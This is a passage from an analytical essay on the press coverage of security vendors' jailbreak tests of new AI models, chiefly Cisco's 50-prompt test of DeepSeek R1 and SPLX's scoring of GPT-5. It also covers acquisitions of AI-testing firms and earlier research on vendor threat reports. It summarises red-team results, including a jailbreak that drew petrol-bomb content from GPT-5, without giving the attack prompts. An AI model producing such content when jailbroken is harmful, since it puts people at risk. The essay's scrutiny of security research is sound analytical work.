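| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August | Tenable, 11 August | 4 | 4 |
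| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 June | 0DIN, 16 June | 7 | 4 |

At least four vendors published on R1 between the Monday when DeepSeek "upset the markets", as Fortune put it, and that Friday. Cisco cited the week's headlines as one reason for its test. 0DIN referred to the news in its title, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*.

The dates and the text show that these firms were following the news, but not why. Publicity is one possible reason, but a model in the headlines also gains users quickly, and the security staff at many companies must have been answering questions about DeepSeek that week. Vendors were among the few who had anything to tell them. The American government's evaluation of R1 came eight months later, and a company couldn't have waited that long to decide whether to let its employees use the model.

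When findings are published while a model is in the news, corrections arrive after attention has moved on. Dyos wrote about Cisco's test for Fortune two days before the team's paper raised o1-preview's failure rate from 26% to 56%, and Fortune's page still had the lower figure in 2026.

### Cisco's 100% in the press

The press reported the 100% figure well. Dyos, Techzine and Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* all said that it came from 50 prompts, so readers could at least see that the sample was small. Press coverage conveyed the comparison with other models less well, although Cisco had published all the scores in a chart.

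Dyos compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model with the lowest rate in Cisco's chart. Somebody who read only that article would think R1 was far easier to attack than any other model. Gizmodo added that Meta's Llama 3.1 had failed 96% of the time, and Futurism wrote that Llama had "flunked almost as badly". Techzine treated Llama as the only other model that had done badly and credited the chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with "robust 'guardrails'", even though attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o had succeeded on 86% of behaviours. TweakTown also contrasted R1 with models from Microsoft, which Cisco hadn't tested.

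Some outlets also made the test sound broader than it was. Gizmodo called R1 the least secure mainstream model to undergo this type of testing so far, but Cisco had compared only six models. Capacity Media's headline, *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, described a sample from one benchmark as "all safety tests". TechRadar's headline, *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, did present the finding as a claim.

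Journalists who looked for a second source often cited another vendor. Gizmodo, Futurism and TweakTown all cited the security firm Adversa AI. Adversa had run its own tests, so it added evidence, but it had much the same interest in the result as Cisco. Some articles also confused the two firms' tests. Wccftech credited Cisco's 50 tests to Adversa, and 9to5Mac described Adversa's work and then wrote that "they" had conducted 50 tests. A reader of several of these articles could easily mistake one experiment for two.

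Neither Dyos nor Gizmodo mentioned that Cisco sells protection for AI systems. Many readers know Cisco as a maker of network equipment and wouldn't have guessed this. Futurism gave its readers a better clue by quoting DJ Sampath and saying that he ran products for AI software at Cisco. Sampath had told *WIRED* that jailbreaks in important systems increase "liability" and "business risk", which is true but is also an argument a vendor would use to sell guardrails to a company's lawyers.

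Dyos asked DeepSeek for comment, but the company didn't immediately respond. Cisco's account therefore went largely unchallenged, except in the comments under its own post. Some readers there asked better questions than most of the articles did, such as how many parameters the tested model had, whether they could reproduce the test and how confident Cisco was that cheap training had caused the problem. One suggested a section on limitations. Others accused Cisco of bias against a Chinese company, or of "pandering to big players".

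### How a score of 11 became "89% of attacks"

SPLX gave GPT-5 an overall score of 11 out of 100 when it had no system prompt. SPLX's report contains no figure of 89%, but Security Boulevard wrote that the model "failed 89% of the time", and Information Security Buzz wrote that it fell for "a whopping 89% of attacks". Security Buzz's *Researchers Expose GPT-5 Jailbreak Flaws, Outperformed by Hardened GPT-4o* reported an "89% jailbreak success rate", and iHLS's *Security Testing Reveals Major Vulnerabilities in GPT-5's Default Configuration* described the model as "vulnerable to 89%" of more than 1,000 prompts.

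The 89% failure rate comes from subtracting GPT-5's overall score of 11 from 100. SPLX's scores give more weight to some groups of tests than to others, so the overall score isn't simply the percentage of scenarios that GPT-5 passed. The chatbot from earlier, for example, passes 50% of the tests for leaks and 90% of the tests for swearing. With equal numbers of each test, it fails 30% overall. If leaks count three times as much as swearing, its score is 60, and subtraction would give a failure rate of 40%.

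The error may be small for GPT-5 without a prompt. Its three published category scores were all below 14, so it probably failed most scenarios in those categories however SPLX combined the scores. The same subtraction is much less reliable for GPT-4o, which without a prompt scored almost 82 for security, 20 for safety and 0 for business alignment. Its real failure rate could have been nearly anything, depending on how many scenarios each category contained. Security Boulevard and Information Security Buzz both reported a failure rate of 71%.

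"Jailbreak success rate" is also wrong because some of the failures in SPLX's suite, such as answering a bank customer's trivia question, aren't jailbreaks. iHLS made another mistake when it called the 11 a "security performance score", since GPT-5's security score was 2.26.

The conversion also changed the apparent result for SPLX's own product. Security Boulevard converted GPT-5's overall scores into failure rates of 43% with the basic prompt and 45% with the hardened one. These rates suggest that hardening let more attacks through, although GPT-5's results had improved in two of SPLX's categories.

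Information Security Buzz and iHLS reported that the hardened GPT-4o failed only 3% of the time but left out the hardened GPT-5. Their readers learned that hardening could be very effective, but not that it had done little for GPT-5, the model in the headline. iHLS also wrote that unnamed "experts" recommend prompt engineering and runtime protection, which closely matches what SPLX sells.

### From one configuration to the whole model

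SPLX's most quoted sentence is "GPT-5's raw model is nearly unusable for enterprise out of the box". By "raw", it meant the model without a system prompt. DIGIT and SecurityWeek both quoted the sentence in full, but SecurityWeek's headline reads *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' for Enterprise*. The headline omits the word "raw" and attributes the warning to "red teams", although only SPLX had said it.

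The website OODA Loop then published a short summary of SecurityWeek's article, which said both firms had concluded that GPT-5 "in its current state, is unsafe for enterprise deployment". NeuralTrust had published one successful attack, a conversation about a petrol bomb, and no scores for business use. After two rounds of coverage, SPLX's opinion of one configuration was being reported as both firms' conclusion about the product OpenAI was selling.

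OODA Loop, iHLS, Security Buzz and SecureWorld all described the firms or their tests as "independent". The firms were independent of each other, and neither belonged to OpenAI. But both sell AI security, and readers will probably take "independent" to mean that the testers had nothing to gain. SPLX also used OpenAI's models to write attacks, so it was not fully independent of OpenAI.

### A university page and the OECD's monitor

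The two GPT-5 claims also reached institutions that readers tend to trust more than a trade website. United Nations University's *AI Social Engineering* repeats the 89% figure and describes SPLX's basic prompt as "standard ChatGPT safety", though SPLX most likely wrote that prompt itself.

The page also lists GPT-5 as failing 43% of business alignment tests with the basic prompt. In SPLX's table, 43.06 is the model's *pass* score for that category, so the failure rate would be closer to 57%. The author takes the failures to mean that the model might leak information or "refuse legitimate business tasks". SPLX was testing whether the model would refuse tasks outside its job, which is nearly the opposite of the second problem.

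SecurityWeek's article quotes GPT-5's reply to the tester as "You came in hot". The university's page changes this to "You stepped in decisively" but keeps the quotation marks. Software that rewrites or translates text often makes this kind of change, but the cause here is unknown.

In text accompanying an infographic made with an "experimental AI infographic generator", United Nations University credits GPT-4o with "superior safety when hardened (97%)" against GPT-5's 55%. Those are overall scores, but the error matters little because the safety scores were 97.62 and 51.57. A bigger problem is that the text suggests better reasoning can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well people can control it. SPLX compared two models that differ in many ways, so its results can't show that reasoning caused the difference. Studies of reasoning models have mostly found either little effect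 or an improvement.

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry for NeuralTrust's demonstration but doesn't mention SPLX's score. The entry classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard. According to its AI-generated explanation, the jailbreak "directly led to harm" because the model produced harmful content, but damage to people and property would come later, "if the instructions are acted upon". The entry also lists physical injury among the types of harm, though nobody reported an injury. "Hazard" would have been the better label, because NeuralTrust's researchers produced the harmful content in a test.

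The OECD warns on the page that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. A vendor's blog post can become an entry within three days, which matters to anyone counting entries to show that AI incidents are rising.

### What readers of the coverage could learn

The table compares two articles on Cisco's result with five accounts of SPLX's.

| Account | Sample size | Comparison models | Configuration | Vendor's interest | Developer's reply | Outside comment |
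|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyos | 50 prompts | o1-preview | Not given | Not mentioned | DeepSeek didn't respond | None |
| Gizmodo | 50 prompts | Llama 3.1 and o1 | Not given | Not mentioned | None | Adversa AI, another vendor |
| Security Boulevard | More than 1,000 scenarios | GPT-4o | All three | Calls SPLX a "vendor" | None, only launch claims | Engineers at CyberArk, from an earlier post |
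| SecurityWeek | Not given | GPT-4o | "Raw" model | Not mentioned | None | None |
| Information Security Buzz | More than 1,000 prompts | GPT-4o | No prompt and basic prompt | Calls SPLX an "AI security startup" | None | Four executives at security companies |
| iHLS | More than 1,000 prompts | GPT-4o | No prompt and basic prompt | "Focused on AI security", but "independent" | None | Unnamed "experts" |
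| United Nations University | More than 1,000 prompts | GPT-4o | All three, one misdescribed | Mentions SPLX's own hardening | None | None |

Most of these accounts gave the sample size and at least one comparison. None mentioned that the vendor sold the kind of protection its report recommended, and none quoted a specialist from outside the security industry. The four executives in Information Security Buzz came from Noma Security, Bugcrowd, SlashNext and Acuvity. The SlashNext executive proposed hardened prompts, live filters and automatic shutdowns, and added that this was "the approach we use in production".

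Two other outlets, SC Media and CyberScoop, obtained replies from OpenAI, and in its reply to CyberScoop, OpenAI pointed readers to a public test. A developer's reply isn't neutral either, because the developer has a product to sell. Security Boulevard noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had both boasted about GPT-5's safety at launch. A journalist with a day to write the story could have asked a university researcher to read SPLX's table, and the researcher might well have noticed that 11 was a weighted score.

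### Who bought the testing firms

Large companies have bought several firms that test AI models. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence on 26 August 2024 for an undisclosed price, as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reported. Cisco had invested in the startup a couple of years earlier. Cisco (2024) confirmed that it completed the deal on 24 September. The team's report on R1 came out four months later, so its publicity can't have helped to sell the company. It may have helped Cisco to show customers what it had bought, and the report twice introduces the researchers as coming from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco.

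SPLX's GPT-5 report came before its acquisition, which Zscaler (2025) announced twelve weeks later, on 3 November 2025. Zscaler said it bought the firm to get its technology for finding a company's AI systems, testing them and governing their use. SecurityWeek's *Zscaler Acquires AI Security Company SPLX* describes a full range of products from the firm, which was founded in 2023. The technology and products could have been reason enough for the purchase without the press coverage.

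| Buyer | Firm | Date | Status at announcement | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Robust Intelligence | 26 August 2024 | Agreed, completed 24 September | Tests and protects AI models |
| Zscaler | SPLX | 3 November 2025 | Completed | Tests and protects AI applications |
| OpenAI | Promptfoo | 9 March 2026 | Agreed | Tests AI applications, partly with open-source tools |
| Anaconda | Enkrypt AI | 5 August 2026 | Completed | AI security, governance and compliance |
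| Cohere | Aisle | October 2026 | Letter of intent | Finds flaws in ordinary software |
| CrowdStrike | Dreadnode | 3 November 2026 | Agreed | Attacks AI models and agents to find flaws |
| CrowdStrike | Fiddler AI | 3 November 2026 | Agreed | Monitors AI agents |

SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026) reports a sale that came 18 months after Enkrypt AI's study of R1, so many other things could have influenced the sale. Otto's *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (2026) covers the newest deals. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the prices, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* cites press reports of about $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler. Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack strategies, the kind of automated testing that makes rapid reports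 possible. CrowdStrike expects to complete both purchases by the end of January 2027.

Two of the buyers develop models themselves. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo had earlier published a report on Grok 4, a model from one of OpenAI's competitors. If it publishes another as part of OpenAI, a competitor will be testing the model. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI will keep improving Promptfoo's open-source tools, which would at least let outsiders rerun such a test. *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (Kovacs, 2026) also lists Anthropic and Cohere among the companies with significant security deals in October 2026.

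Cohere's planned purchase of Aisle shows why timing alone is weak evidence that a vendor's claim led to a deal. Aisle claimed that its system had found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in the latest release of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had found none. Cohere announced its plan to buy the firm in the same week, according to BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle*. The two companies had presumably been talking for some time, so the claim is unlikely to have caused the deal, although it suited the announcement.

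Testing whether rapid reports make a vendor more valuable would require comparing firms that publish them with similar firms that don't. There are still few deals to compare. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in cybersecurity in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before.

### Research on an older kind of vendor report

Security companies published free reports long before they tested chatbots. Since about 2010, many have described hacking campaigns they discovered, while selling fuller private reports and protection. *A tale of two cybers*, by Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, is the best study of how business interests affect these publications. It describes a typical report as having two parts, one on a threat and one on the products that would reduce it. Cisco's post and SPLX's report fit that description.

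In 2015, a researcher then at the Russian security company Kaspersky wrote that firms intend a public report to be a "PR-coup" that attracts customers and earns the industry's respect. No vendor in the AI cases has described its motives as openly.

Maschmeyer and colleagues expected firms to favour reporting on campaigns with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They also expected firms to neglect attacks on charities, activists and journalists, who can rarely pay for expensive protection. To test this, they collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from companies and 71 from independent research centres. They recorded each campaign's targets, the victims' locations and the government blamed for it.

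Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society, and 22 made it their main subject. When companies blamed a state for such an attack, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres blamed those three in 6 of 17 cases.

The researchers then followed three campaigns in detail, including one involving APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. In one of the group's operations, 21% of the targets were in civil society and 24% were in government, but 42 of the companies' 57 reports on APT28 didn't mention civil society. SecureWorks published its first report on the group's password theft one day after another firm revealed that APT28 had broken into the Democratic National Committee's network.

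This is good evidence of a pattern but weaker evidence of its cause. Nobody knows the true share of attacks that hit civil society, so 13% can't be compared with a correct figure. Maschmeyer and colleagues admit that the independent centres have their own bias towards such victims. One of them, Deibert, directs Citizen Lab, the university research centre that first documented all three campaigns. The researchers accept that their data don't allow a causal analysis, and they describe the companies' failures as omissions, not active discrimination.

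An industry reply in Cybersecurity Dive is that a company may reasonably focus on its main business and expertise, and that taxpayers should fund government bodies to fill the gaps. Maschmeyer himself told the same outlet that public reports are a "great and rich source of information", but he wanted organizations to remember that the reports leave out many relevant threats.

The equivalent for AI would be to look for tests that vendors don't publish. If the same incentives apply, vendors should publish many reports on famous models that failed and few on obscure models or models that resisted attack. Some evidence goes against this. SPLX also reported on Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are less famous than GPT-5, and both 0DIN and F5 Labs publish results for models that do well. Selective publication is a greater concern with single demonstrations, because a firm has little to announce when its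 attack fails.

Outsiders can also fill gaps in vendors' reporting on AI models more easily than in their reporting on hacking campaigns. A company that does not report an attack on a Tibetan charity may be the only one with the evidence, but anyone who pays for access to a language model can usually test it again, at least until the developer changes or withdraws it.

### Whether the reports influence buyers

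No study appears to have measured whether rapid reports change what companies buy or which models they use. Maschmeyer and colleagues examined what firms publish but didn't follow its effect on customers. The sales language, including offers of free scans, shows that vendors hoped to win customers, but not whether the offers led to any sales.

The vendors could measure part of the effect. SPLX could have counted how many readers of the GPT-5 report booked a scan and how many of those became customers, then compared the numbers with an ordinary week. It would be harder to learn whether anyone avoided GPT-5 because of the report, since a company may have several reasons to delay and the press was reporting other criticism of the model at the time.

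In the comments under Cisco's post, one reader hoped that people would stop using R1 for now, and another thanked Cisco for a "real life demo on Cisco AI solution". A third reader pointed out that Nvidia and Amazon had just begun to offer R1 to their customers, and asked Cisco if the reader was missing something.
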